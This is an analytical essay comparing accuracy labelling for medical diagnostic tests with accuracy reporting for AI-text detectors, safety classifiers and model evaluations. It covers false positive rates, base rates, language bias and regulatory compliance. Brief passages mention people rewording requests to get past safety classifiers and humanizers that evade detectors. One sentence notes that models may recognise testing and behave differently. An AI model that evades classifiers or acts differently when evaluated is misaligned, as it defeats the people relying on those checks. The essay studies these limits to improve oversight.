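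A company that chooses a classifier by its overall accuracy may get the worse one for its purpose if it can tolerate very few false positives. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that safety classifiers were more accurate overall when they reasoned before answering. But with false positives held to 1%, one classifier caught 13.8% of harmful text with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a positive result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran detectors on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers relaxed the confidence threshold and also counted essays labelled "mixed" as positive. Applicants usually submit several essays, so the rate per applicant is higher than the rate per essay. If the false positive rate is 1% per essay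 and errors are independent, someone who submits five essays has nearly a 5% chance of at least one false flag.

### When a second test helps

Drug-test makers require confirmation because two tests together can be much more specific than either alone. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated Covid testing in 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected. A rapid test found 14,000 of the infections and gave 2,400 false positives. Checking every positive with a laboratory test reduced the false positives to 48, but also reduced the infections found to 12,600.

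The 48 comes from multiplying the two false positive rates, 3% and 2%. That is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that healthy people who get a false positive on the rapid test are no more likely than other healthy people to get one on the laboratory test. In the worst case, everyone who would get a false positive on the laboratory test also gets one on the rapid test, and 1,600 false positives remain.

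Tests tend to fail together when they rely on the same signal. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* says that tests can reasonably be assumed independent only if they are based on different biology. Mass spectrometry is a good check on a drug cup because it relies on a different signal. Phentermine can set off the cup's amphetamine strip, but mass spectrometry can distinguish the two drugs because their molecules differ in mass. Repeating the same test gives much weaker evidence, and *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends using a different one where possible.

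In the earlier example, AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays. Running the flagged essays through the same detector again would normally reproduce the same 99 false accusations. Running them through a different detector with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave about one false accusation and 81 correct flags.

Some evidence suggests that detectors can check each other in this way. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a Pangram model and an unrelated detector, Binoculars-Falcon, on 1.77 million human-written web pages. Both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Their failures to flag AI text were correlated, however (0.27 on one benchmark), and those of two Pangram detectors were more strongly correlated (0.43). So a second detector from another developer may protect an innocent writer quite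 well, but two clean results are weaker evidence of human authorship than they seem.

Results from web pages may not hold for student essays. If both detectors tend to flag people writing in a second language, their errors will coincide in a class with many such students. Agha and Anwar (2026), in *Algorithmic Penalty for Non-Native Voices in Medical Publishing*, have registered a plan to measure how often five commercial detectors agree on older medical papers, including some from institutions outside the English-speaking world.

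Human judgment isn't necessarily independent of the detector's score either. An instructor who has seen a high score may read the essay more suspiciously. Under STARD 2015, researchers should report whether the people who established the right answer had seen the test result, and a university could keep the score from a second reader for the same reason.

Evaluations need this check too. One negative result from an evaluation with 60% sensitivity would cut the 20% probability to 9.5%, and a second from an independent evaluation with the same sensitivity would cut it to about 4%. But if both evaluations fail because the testers prompted the model badly in the same way, the second adds almost nothing. A label for a single tool normally can't show whether two tools fail together, because that requires testing both on the same cases. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*,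 Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) note that it is hard to work out the accuracy of a combination from studies of each test alone.

### The numbers a label needs

Reporting standards already cover most of the relevant information. STARD 2015 has 30 items, including the intended use, how the researchers found their participants, why they chose the threshold, and how severe the disease was in participants who had it. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for tests that use AI, has 40. According to the checklist for Agha and Anwar's study *AUDIT-AI*, the new items cover the intended end user, how the developers built and tested the tool, and whether the condition is as common in the test data as in the intended population.

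QUADAS-3, a tool for judging the quality of accuracy studies, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now assess each accuracy estimate separately instead of judging the study as a whole. This approach suits studies of AI detectors, since one study might give a sound figure for long essays and a doubtful one for short ones.

These standards apply to research papers, and voluntary reporting has had modest results. Evaluations of the original 2003 version of STARD found that papers reported, on average, only 1.4 more of its items than before. Outside researchers also can't report what vendors don't disclose, and the *AUDIT-AI* checklist lists how the detectors were developed as undisclosed. A legal duty on makers could require them to provide such information.

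The arithmetic suggests that a useful label should contain at least:

- The tested population, including where the samples came from, when the maker collected them, and how many were borderline cases.
- The threshold, whether the customer can change it, and whether the maker chose it before seeing the test data.
- The false positive rate and the false negative rate (100% minus the sensitivity) at that threshold, each with an interval showing its statistical uncertainty.
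- Predictive values at several base rates.

A small uncertainty in a detector's false positive rate can greatly change the share of its flags that are right. Suppose a maker tests its detector on 300 human essays and wrongly flags three. The measured false positive rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. If sensitivity is 90% and AI wrote 1% of a college's essays, between 24% and 73% of flags could be right. With 30,000 human essays and the same measured rate, the range narrows to between 45% and 51%. In Jabarian and Imas's study, Pangram flagged none of 192 human résumés, but its true false positive rate could still be 1.5%.

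For the illustrative essay detector, the predictive values would look like this:

| Share of essays that AI wrote | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged essays that AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 99% | 9.2% |

A reader can find the nearest row without knowing the formula. *HALLMARK* gives such figures for citation checkers. It reports that when 2% of citations are fabricated, about 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms.

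### What a label cannot settle in advance

The table is useful only to someone who has a rough idea of the base rate, and few instructors do. A college could try to estimate the rate from the detector's results. If the detector flags 189 of 10,000 essays, the stated error rates imply that AI wrote about 100 of the 10,000. But if the false positive rate on this college's essays is really 1.5%, the same 189 flags imply only about 44. Published base rates may also use the wrong unit. *HALLMARK* points out that studies of fabricated citations usually report how many papers contain one, but the calculation requires the share of citations that are fabricated, which is lower.

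People also change their behaviour to avoid detection. Students can run AI text through "humanizer" software, and someone seeking harmful instructions can reword a request until the classifier lets it through. This lowers sensitivity, so a larger share of flags are wrong even if the false positive rate stays the same. If evasion cut the essay detector's sensitivity from 90% to 30%, the share of flags that are right would fall from 91% to 77% where AI wrote 10% of essays, and from 48% to 23% where it wrote 1%.

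AI models change as well, so a detector's measured sensitivity may not apply to text from a model released a month later. Specificity could also drift if people who read a lot of AI text begin to write like it. A maker can print the test date and the models whose text it used, but can't measure accuracy on models that don't exist yet. Jabarian and Imas expect their results to go out of date for these reasons. They recommend routine public audits, like regulators' stress tests of banks, so that users can reset their thresholds before abuse becomes widespread.

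## Controlled tests of AI tools outside their stated conditions

AI-content detectors do best on long passages that either a person or an AI model wrote in full. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages of six kinds, including news, novels and restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write matching ones. They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source one, RoBERTa. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%.

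Jabarian and Imas also tested the kind of cap on false positives that they recommend to buyers. Under a cap of 0.01%, Pangram missed about 1% of the text from most of the models. GPTZero and Originality.ai did badly under that cap but much better under a cap of 1%, and RoBERTa missed most AI text under every cap. However, the sample had fewer than 2,000 human passages, so a detector could meet the 0.01% cap only by producing no false positives, and Pangram's true false positive rate could still be about 0.15%.

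Later tests had similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 4% overall and 10% of the fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that newer AI models wrote from a simple prompt. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. However, the human texts came from a public benchmark, so the makers could have trained their detectors on them.

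### Unsupported languages and short texts

Turnitin, Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and Copyleaks do not list Kazakh as a supported language, and Turnitin returns no report for it. A Kazakh university can still download a free detector. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested five such detectors, all trained on English, on 1,530 Kazakh passages that predate ChatGPT. Four of them flagged 12%, 26%, 59% and 81% of the passages as AI-written. The fifth flagged none of these passages and none of the AI text.

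Ozaman reset each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%, but none then caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages. Ozaman, a native speaker, judged only 33 of a sample of 52 human passages to be sound, because others broke off or read like translations. But the worst detector also flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages as AI.

Commercial detectors seem to cope better with other languages, and they mainly err by missing AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of non-English AI text, compared with 36.3% for one open detector and 15.1% for another, Binoculars. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from before the spread of AI writing. A customer who relied on its English results when checking text in other languages would therefore miss a lot of AI text but wrongly accuse few people.

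Short texts cause errors that are harder to predict. Jabarian and Imas tested 160 human passages of fewer than 50 words. The false positive rate on the shortest restaurant reviews was 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, and both rates were lower for other kinds of text. Originality.ai rejected some of the passages as too short, much as Turnitin's detector does.

In Ozaman's test, cutting passages to their first 50 words raised one free detector's false positive rate from 26% to 88% but lowered another's from 81% to 14%. Ozaman also trained a detector on Kazakh text, and its false positive rate rose from 7.6% to 24.4% on the short excerpts. This was partly because the AI texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so it was more likely to classify short texts as AI. Resetting the threshold brought the rate down to 1.0%. A detector's maker can measure this effect and sometimes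 correct it. Customers can't infer from tests of other detectors how much the false positive rate will change on short texts, or even whether it will rise or fall.

### Text that a person wrote and an AI model edited

Some scientific conferences let peer reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to write it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors can distinguish polished reviews from AI-written ones. They had AI models improve the grammar, flow and clarity of human reviews from 2017 or earlier, and write other reviews from scratch. Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and GPTZero 95.8%. Each also labelled about 3% of the polished reviews "AI", although its "mixed" label would have fitted better.

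*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found much higher flagging rates for 642 abstracts of published papers. The table shows the share of texts each detector flagged in the two studies.

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews from 2017 or earlier, unedited | 0% | 1% |
| Human reviews polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Abstracts from 2013–2015, unedited | 0% | 0% |
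| The same abstracts rewritten by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Abstracts from 2023–2025, as published | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| The same abstracts rewritten by AI | 80.1% | 48.5% |

Much of the gap between 3% and 64% probably comes from the instructions to the AI model. Saha and colleagues told it to preserve the content and discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter. Karr and colleagues asked it to improve the prose and make it sound more human, so their result is weak evidence about students who only correct their grammar. The studies also counted flags differently, with Saha and colleagues counting only the label "AI" and Karr and colleagues counting any score of at least 0.5.

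The 2023–2025 abstracts are harder to interpret because some authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology abstracts. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or the detector may react to theological vocabulary, and the data can't separate these explanations.

Even the lower rate is a problem for a large conference. Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a 3% false positive rate would mean about 2,250 wrongful accusations. The rate also depended on which model polished the text, and for Pangram it ranged from 0.5% with GPT-5 to 5.5% with a Qwen model. AI translation caused a comparable problem, but edits in the style of Grammarly, a grammar checker, did not.

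For a conference that bans AI entirely, the error would instead be labelling a polished review "human". Pangram did this for 74.7% of the polished reviews and GPTZero for only 10.5%. The two detectors look almost identical under one rule but are very different under another, so a label would have to give figures for each decision.

Makers of new detection methods sometimes report this kind of loss themselves. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) found that its method ranks an AI text above a human draft 93.5% of the time if the draft is unedited, and 77.7% of the time if an AI model has heavily edited it. The paper also says it is an open question whether a threshold set on one kind of text keeps its false positive rate on another. Both statements could go almost unchanged into the limitations section of a diagnostic test's package insert.

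### People writing in a second language

The best-known evidence of bias in AI detectors comes from a 2023 experiment described in Liang (2025), *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. The experiment tested seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had especially predictable wording, a feature many early detectors used as a sign of AI.

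Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is much better than in 2023, when even the best detector flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but still far too high for disciplinary use. With only 91 TOEFL essays, the true rate for similar writers could be from about 16% to 33%. The essays have also been available to researchers since the first study, so Plagramme may have been trained on them.

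The same researchers found no consistent bias against non-native writers in Czech. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren. Learners of Czech wrote less predictably than native speakers, probably because Czech has many word endings to get wrong. A warning about non-native writers that is right for English may therefore be wrong for another language.

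Larger tests suggest that bias against English learners persists but is usually smaller. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 detectors on student essays. According to Pindrop, the company behind the research, most of them flagged English learners more often than native speakers, but the difference was usually small and varied by detector. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin has reported a significant difference only for texts under 300 words. If that is right, Turnitin's minimum length removes most of the problem, but the evidence comes from Turnitin itself.

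Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, had a better way to separate language from authorship. They used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each with a version that a native speaker had edited for Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. The effect of fluent English depended on the detector, as human editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%. The researchers tested no commercial detectors, so these rates don't apply to the products that most universities buy.

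A detector with a low false positive rate can still miss much AI-written text. Binoculars flagged almost none of these manuscripts, but when Saha and colleagues set its threshold to avoid false positives, it caught only about half of the fully AI-written reviews from older models and about a fifth of those from newer ones.

Evidence on dialects is weaker. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on more than 200,000 pairs of human and AI texts. On a combined accuracy score from 0 to 1, the detector Desklib got 0.93 for essays by Black students but 0.27 for short texts in African American English. It got only 0.47 for short texts in standard American English, so much of the drop probably comes from the texts' length and informality. The scores also can't be converted into false positive rates, so they don't show how many speakers of a dialect a detector would wrongly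 accuse.

### Safety classifiers

Safety classifiers also lose accuracy in unfamiliar languages. *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset for testing AI safety in African languages, showed that specialised classifiers did worse than general-purpose AI models at judging whether requests were safe. The classifiers flagged too many harmless requests or missed harmful ones. A company that adds such a classifier to a chatbot for an African market can't assume it will err on the side of caution.

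A test therefore has to report both kinds of error. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports both for 11 existing classifiers, including three versions of Llama Guard, on ordinary requests. For requests reworded to evade the classifier, it reports only how often the classifier recognises them as unsafe. The results for reworded requests, like those from the all-harmful test set in *Baszta*, can't reveal over-flagging, so a buyer would need to read both sets of results together.

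Classifiers also flag harmless text that sounds dangerous. A benchmark called XSTest includes requests such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?", in which "bomb" means to fail. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its new classifier, LR-Guard, wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest after training on a different dataset. XSTest's prompts were chosen to be confusing, so the rate on ordinary requests would probably be lower. It would be useful for makers to publish both rates, because a homework service and a crime-fiction website would get quite different numbers of confusing requests.

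A change of purpose is harder to test fairly. *UniGuard* (2026) compares classifiers built to moderate chats, check the steps an AI agent takes, or enforce a policy that the customer writes. It converts all of their labels to "safe" or "unsafe" to put them on one scale, which discards distinctions that some of them were designed to make. A classifier that scores badly may therefore still be the best one for enforcing, say, a bank's rules on financial advice. The makers' statements of purpose would help a buyer see which comparisons are relevant.

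### Evaluations

An evaluation has construct validity if it measures the ability or tendency it is meant to measure. A mathematics benchmark lacks construct validity if models can pass by remembering published answers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It concludes that the field needs better practices and reporting standards for establishing construct validity, and provides a checklist. It also warns that policymakers may act on a benchmark whose tasks are only weakly linked to what it is meant to measure.

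For example, *AfriGuard* found that a model's safety in African languages was closely linked to its skill in them, so tests may overestimate how well models refuse harmful requests. A model that barely understands a request can't give much help with it, and a test might count that failure as safe behaviour. The same model could become less safe as it gets better at the language.

Tests of AI detectors can have this flaw too. Ozaman found that a simple statistical model could separate human from AI text almost perfectly using 23 surface features, such as punctuation and the spread of sentence lengths. This was partly because the human texts were excerpts from web pages while the AI texts were complete compositions. A detector could score well by relying on that difference, which would be useless for judging student essays.

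Results also depend on how hard the testers try, including how they word the prompt, which tools they give the model, how long they let it reason and how many attempts they allow. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries once will almost certainly record a failure, but one who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A single-attempt evaluation would be a poor basis for deciding that the model is safe to release, although it might be a fair guide to how the model behaves for an ordinary customer.

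Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in normal use.

A label for an evaluation could list the prompts, tools and number of attempts, and state which decision they suit. It could also state that a failure shows only what the model did with that amount of effort. But the testers couldn't state how much better the model would do with methods they had not thought of.

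### Which losses a label could warn about

A maker can state a loss of accuracy on a label if others who repeated the measurement would find roughly the same loss. For a given version of a detector, the losses from short texts and unsupported languages are repeatable in this way. A higher false positive rate for English learners is too, if the maker measures it for its own product. A single figure for polished text would mislead, but the maker could give a range and describe how the text was edited.

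Deliberate evasion reduced detection by widely different amounts in different studies. Saha and colleagues ran fully AI-written reviews through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer". GPTZero still labelled 87% of them "AI", while Pangram labelled 45% "AI" and another 48% "mixed". Karr and colleagues used the same company's product on abstracts, and over 96% of the AI rewrites escaped both detectors. Jabarian and Imas used a different humanizer, StealthGPT, and found that Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages while GPTZero missed about half or more. The studies used different texts, settings and software versions, any of which could explain the disagreement. A maker that printed one of these figures would give customers little idea of how its detector would perform against a new humanizer.

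Humanizers can also harm honest users. When Saha and colleagues applied one to polished human reviews, the share that GPTZero labelled "AI" rose from 3% to 66%. A student who uses a humanizer to avoid a false accusation could therefore make one more likely.

AI text can evade detectors without special software. Epoch AI gave AI models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors had caught nearly all the text from simple prompts, but they missed 10% to 18% of these imitations, and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. A label could warn that imitation reduces sensitivity, but the size of the reduction will vary with the model and the subject.

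Detectors are also less sensitive to text from new AI models, though the size of the drop varies greatly between detectors. In the study by Saha and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT, an open detector, caught all the simplest AI-written reviews from two older models, but only 72% of those from a set with more varied prompts and mostly newer models. Pangram's rate fell only from 100% to 97%. Al Ali and colleagues found that Plagramme missed 1% to 4% of Czech texts by two OpenAI models but 35% of those by Meta's Llama.

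Epoch AI points out that commercial detectors can also change without notice. An accuracy figure therefore needs a version number, and the maker needs to repeat the tests after an update, because the update could make a printed warning too strong or too weak.

### What the tests cannot show about harm

Real texts are often less clear-cut than the ones in these tests. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The two detectors gave different labels to 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Nobody knows how the journalists wrote the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right. The paper also used an older version of Pangram than most of the 2026 tests did.

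The harm also depends on who reviews a flag. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites one study in which five people who used AI every day made a single error on 300 articles, and another in which participants in a Japanese survey recognised human text only 31.5% of the time. The tasks were too different for the figures to be directly comparable, but the results suggest that human review could correct most of a detector's mistakes at one university and few at another.

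No test described here tracked whether a tool's result led to a punishment, a deleted comment or a decision to release a model. Karr and colleagues state that they didn't study student essays or actual sanctions. Measuring the harm would require records of how often people used the tool outside its stated conditions, what they did with the results, and how many of those decisions were wrong.

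## How diagnostic tests are used in practice, against their labels

The most detailed records of how diagnostic tests are used against their labels come from US sites that may run only waived tests, such as doctors' offices, nursing homes and pharmacies. These sites must pay a fee every two years and follow the maker's current instructions. Federal law requires no training for their staff. A government surveyor who visits one therefore mostly checks whether staff follow the package insert.

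### Waived sites

From April 2002 to November 2004, about 150 federal and state surveyors took a questionnaire to 4,214 of these sites. Howerton, Anderson and colleagues (2005), in *Good Laboratory Practices for Waived Testing Sites*, reported that 12% of the sites lacked current instructions for the tests they used. They also found that 21% did not run the quality control the manufacturer required (usually testing a sample with a known result), 18% reported results in the wrong terms or units, and 6% used expired materials.

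Another 6% skipped a confirmatory test that the instructions called for, such as the one after a rapid throat swab for streptococcus. That figure may be too low, because many sites probably ran no test that needed confirming.

Most of these lapses are procedural errors. A nurse who uses an expired strip on the right patient for the right purpose has ignored the insert but stayed within the intended use. The surveyors did find some clear off-label use. A few sites used glucose meters for glucose tolerance tests, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, although the makers' instructions did not list that purpose. But the survey does not report how many such cases there were, or how many doctors drew the wrong conclusion from a properly run test. It is therefore better evidence on whether people read inserts than on whether they keep to the intended use.

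Surveyors chose the sites partly for convenience, not at random, though few sites refused. Howerton (2005), in a presentation also called *Good Laboratory Practices for Waived Testing Sites*, compared the sample with all US waived sites. Physicians' offices made up 47% of the sample and 46% of all sites, but home health agencies were only 3% of the sample and 8% of all sites. The surveyors also didn't measure how often the sites got wrong results, so the survey can't show how much harm the lapses did.

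Staff turnover probably explains part of the problem. The people running the tests had changed within the past year at 43% of the sites. In a smaller study of laboratories in the Pacific Northwest, 25% of staff had learned the test from another employee and 17% had taught themselves from the instructions. Makers also revise their inserts, but 701 of the 3,317 sites that surveyors asked did not routinely check for changes, so staff there would learn of a new warning only if someone happened to read it.

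Earlier, smaller surveys found worse results. *CLIA Enrollment and Certification* (2001), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), described visits to waived laboratories and small microscopy laboratories in Colorado and Ohio. About half of the laboratories had no instructions on site, did not follow them, or ran tests they were not authorized to run.

CMS then sent surveyors to 270 laboratories that ran waived tests in eight more states. Some were cutting urine dipsticks and stool-test cards into pieces to make them last longer, which upset the balance of chemicals and specimen. One was using the wrong software for its cholesterol instrument. The surveyors reported that most sites wanted to do the right thing and were eager to change once somebody explained the problem. That suggests ignorance more than defiance, although people may well tell an inspector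 they want to comply even when they don't.

### Licensing and visits

Three of the eight states in that pilot, Idaho, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, had licensing programmes for laboratories. The other five did not. Laboratories in the licensing states did much better on most items:

| Finding | States with licensing (108 laboratories) | States without (162 laboratories) |
|---|---|---|
| No current instructions | 17% | 42% |
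| Did not follow the instructions | 5% | 24% |
| Skipped the maker's quality control | 6% | 28% |
| Used expired materials | 1% | 9% |
| Received a letter confirming compliance | 77% | 33% |

The comparison is weaker than it looks. CMS counted a state as licensing if it had any additional rules for laboratories, even if those rules did not include inspection. Two states also account for much of the gap. In the non-licensing group, New York had 39 of the 68 laboratories without current instructions, and Arizona had 25 of the 46 that skipped quality control. Without New York, the share lacking current instructions falls from 42% to 28%, and without Arizona, the share skipping quality control falls from 28% to 16%. Each state used its own surveyors, so some of the remaining difference could come from how strict they were.

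The whole pilot covered 436 facilities, including microscopy laboratories. Surveyors later returned to 82 of the facilities and found that 61 had improved. This is encouraging, but the states chose which facilities to revisit and used different definitions of improvement. New York reported that only a quarter of its 28 revisited laboratories had fully carried out the recommendations. The pilot also had no comparison group of unvisited laboratories.

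CMS then visited about 2% of waived sites each year, mainly to educate them (*Certificate of Waiver Laboratory Project*). Dyer's *CLIAC Update* (2015) reports that 13% of the sites visited in 2014 skipped the manufacturer's quality control and 7% lacked the current insert, both well below the 2002–2004 levels. It also reports that the share of visits that found no problems rose from 18% in 2010 to 48% in 2014.

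Better education may have caused the improvement, since CMS was also handing out a booklet on waived testing. However, raising the share of problem-free visits was an official performance target, and the surveyors who judged each visit worked for the programme that had to meet it. Dyer's slides also don't give the number of sites visited each year. The fall in specific lapses, such as not having the current insert, is somewhat better evidence, because a surveyor can simply check whether the insert is there.

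Laboratories that run more complex tests are normally inspected every two years. CMS's *Top 10 Standard-Level Deficiencies* reports that the most common fault in 2024 was failing to set or monitor proper conditions for storage and for running the test. Inspectors found it in 818 laboratories, or 5.0%. That is lower than the 13% of waived sites that skipped quality control in 2014, but the two figures concern different rules and years. The inspected laboratories also employ trained staff, so even a fair comparison would not show that inspection explains the whole difference.

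### Expert laboratories that modify approved tests

Specialists also depart from labels, but in quite different ways. In *Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays*, published online in JAMA Oncology in December 2017, Kim, Bartley and colleagues studied tests that help doctors choose cancer drugs by detecting mutations in three genes. They used results from proficiency testing, in which the College of American Pathologists sends laboratories samples with known mutations and grades their answers.

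The researchers analysed 6,897 results on 35 samples. More than 60% of the laboratories that used an FDA-approved kit said they had changed the approved procedure. G2 Intelligence's *LDTs, FDA-Approved Companion Diagnostics Perform Similarly* (2018) lists some of the changes. Laboratories used a kit on types of specimen or tumour for which the FDA had not approved it, accepted samples with too little tumour tissue, or did not measure the amount of DNA first.

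The 60% figure covers only laboratories that used approved kits. CLN Stat's *Cancer Genetics Test-off* reports that only about 15% of participants used such kits, so roughly one participating laboratory in eleven had modified an approved kit. The rest of the participants used their own tests.

Despite the changes, users of the approved kits gave the right answer more than 97% of the time across the three genes, as did laboratories that had developed their own tests. Laboratory-developed tests did better on BRAF (96.6% against 93.0%), and approved kits did better on EGFR (99.1% against 97.6%). Most of the BRAF gap came from one mutation, V600K, which users of approved kits reported correctly only 66% of the time.

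These results are good evidence against treating off-label use as harmful in itself. Even if the laboratories with modified kits supplied 60% of the kit users' results and made all of the kit users' errors, a 3% error rate for all kit users would mean only a 5% error rate for the modified kits. If changing the procedure usually ruined the test, the overall error rate would have been much higher.

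However, the study doesn't show that the kits work on every specimen outside the label, because a laboratory that accepts biopsies with too little tumour tissue may not have received one in the proficiency test. Daniel Hayes, an oncologist who wrote an editorial on the study, warned against extending the results to more complex tumour tests. "One assumes that it is still accurate, but you don't know," he told CLN Stat about laboratories that don't follow the maker's instructions.

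Other tests can do worse when laboratories adapt them. *External quality assessment demonstrates that PD-L1 22C3 and SP263 assays are systematically different* describes a similar scheme for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide whether to give a cancer patient immunotherapy. In the pilot round, 6 of the 11 laboratories that used the 22C3 antibody in their own procedures failed, compared with 1 of the 7 that used the approved test. With so few laboratories, the difference could be due to chance. But PD-L1 testing depends on how strongly a stain colours the tissue, so small changes in procedure probably matter more than they do in a test for the presence of a mutation.

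Some changes are routine maintenance. *Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics*, a review of the rules for pathologists, explains that a new batch of antibody may behave differently from the last, so the laboratory may have to change the dilution or the incubation time to keep its results the same. The review argues that FDA has probably underestimated how much of this work laboratories do. A regulator who counted every such change as misuse would get an alarming figure that had little to do with patients' safety.

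A pathologist who adjusts a stain and a clerk who cuts up dipsticks both depart from the package insert, but only the pathologist has to validate the change, is trained to do so, and regularly receives outside samples that would expose a bad result. A university that runs an AI detector on an unsupported type of text is usually closer to the clerk, because nobody sends it essays of known authorship to check its results.

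### Glucose meters in critically ill patients

Hospital staff use small meters to measure glucose in a drop of blood from a fingertip. In critically ill patients, poor circulation or certain drugs can make the reading wrong. Many makers have left these patients out of their meters' intended-use statements, and using one of those meters on them is use on the wrong population.

A wrong reading can lead to the wrong treatment. In *Accuracy of different methods for blood glucose measurement in critically ill patients*, test strips used on fingertip blood overestimated glucose in 8 cases, a fifth of the total. A doctor who relies on such a reading may give insulin to a patient whose glucose is already low. The paper advises intensive care units to avoid the strips. *Pseudohyperglycemia Secondary to High-Dose Intravenous Vitamin C Managed as Diabetic Ketoacidosis* describes a case in which vitamin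 C caused a falsely high reading, and doctors treated the patient for a dangerous complication of diabetes.

*Accuracy of blood-glucose measurements using glucose meters and arterial blood gas analyzers* (Inoue, Egi and colleagues, 2013) found 21 studies that compared bedside blood-glucose measurements in critically ill adults with those of a central laboratory. Studies like these measure the error, but not how many hospitals use a meter outside its label or how many patients come to harm.

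A patient group may also be missing from the label only because nobody has done the necessary study. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* tested several meters for possible use on newborns in poorer countries. Three Accu-Chek models that the maker does not offer for newborns were accurate enough for treatment decisions in every bench test. They were also cheaper than the meters sold for newborns and critically ill patients. The instructions for another meter, GlucoNavii, contain conflicting statements about newborns, so a nurse reading them could not tell whether the label covers that use.

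In November 2014, CMS tried to change practice with a memo reminding hospitals of their duty to validate these meters when using them outside their instructions. According to Dyer, hospitals may use a waived meter off-label, but the test then counts as high complexity and the hospital must establish its performance. This is hard at the bedside, where nurses run most of the tests, because high-complexity testing has its own rules on staff qualifications. CMS withdrew the memo, reissued it as a draft, and asked hospitals how they used the meters and what problems they had.

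In 2014, FDA cleared Nova Biomedical's StatStrip meter for use throughout the hospital, including on critically ill patients. The vitamin C case report describes it as the only meter approved for fingertip testing in intensive care. A hospital that buys it can comply with the label without changing its routine, though the bench study of meters for newborns found that Nova's products cost the most. It is unclear how many hospitals switched, or whether they did so because of the memo.

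### COVID-19 antigen tests in people without symptoms

FDA first authorised many rapid antigen tests only for people whom a health care provider suspected of having COVID-19, usually within a few days of their first symptoms. Nursing homes, schools and employers wanted to use the tests to screen people who felt well. This is also use on the wrong population, since the intended-use statements fairly clearly did not cover such screening.

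The regulator, CMS, temporarily suspended the rule from December 7, 2020, allowing laboratories to use these tests on people without symptoms, which was outside FDA's authorisation (*Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Post-Public Health Emergency (PHE) Guidance*, 2023). CMS also let laboratories use expired chemicals while supplies were short. Both exceptions ended with the public health emergency on May 11, 2023.

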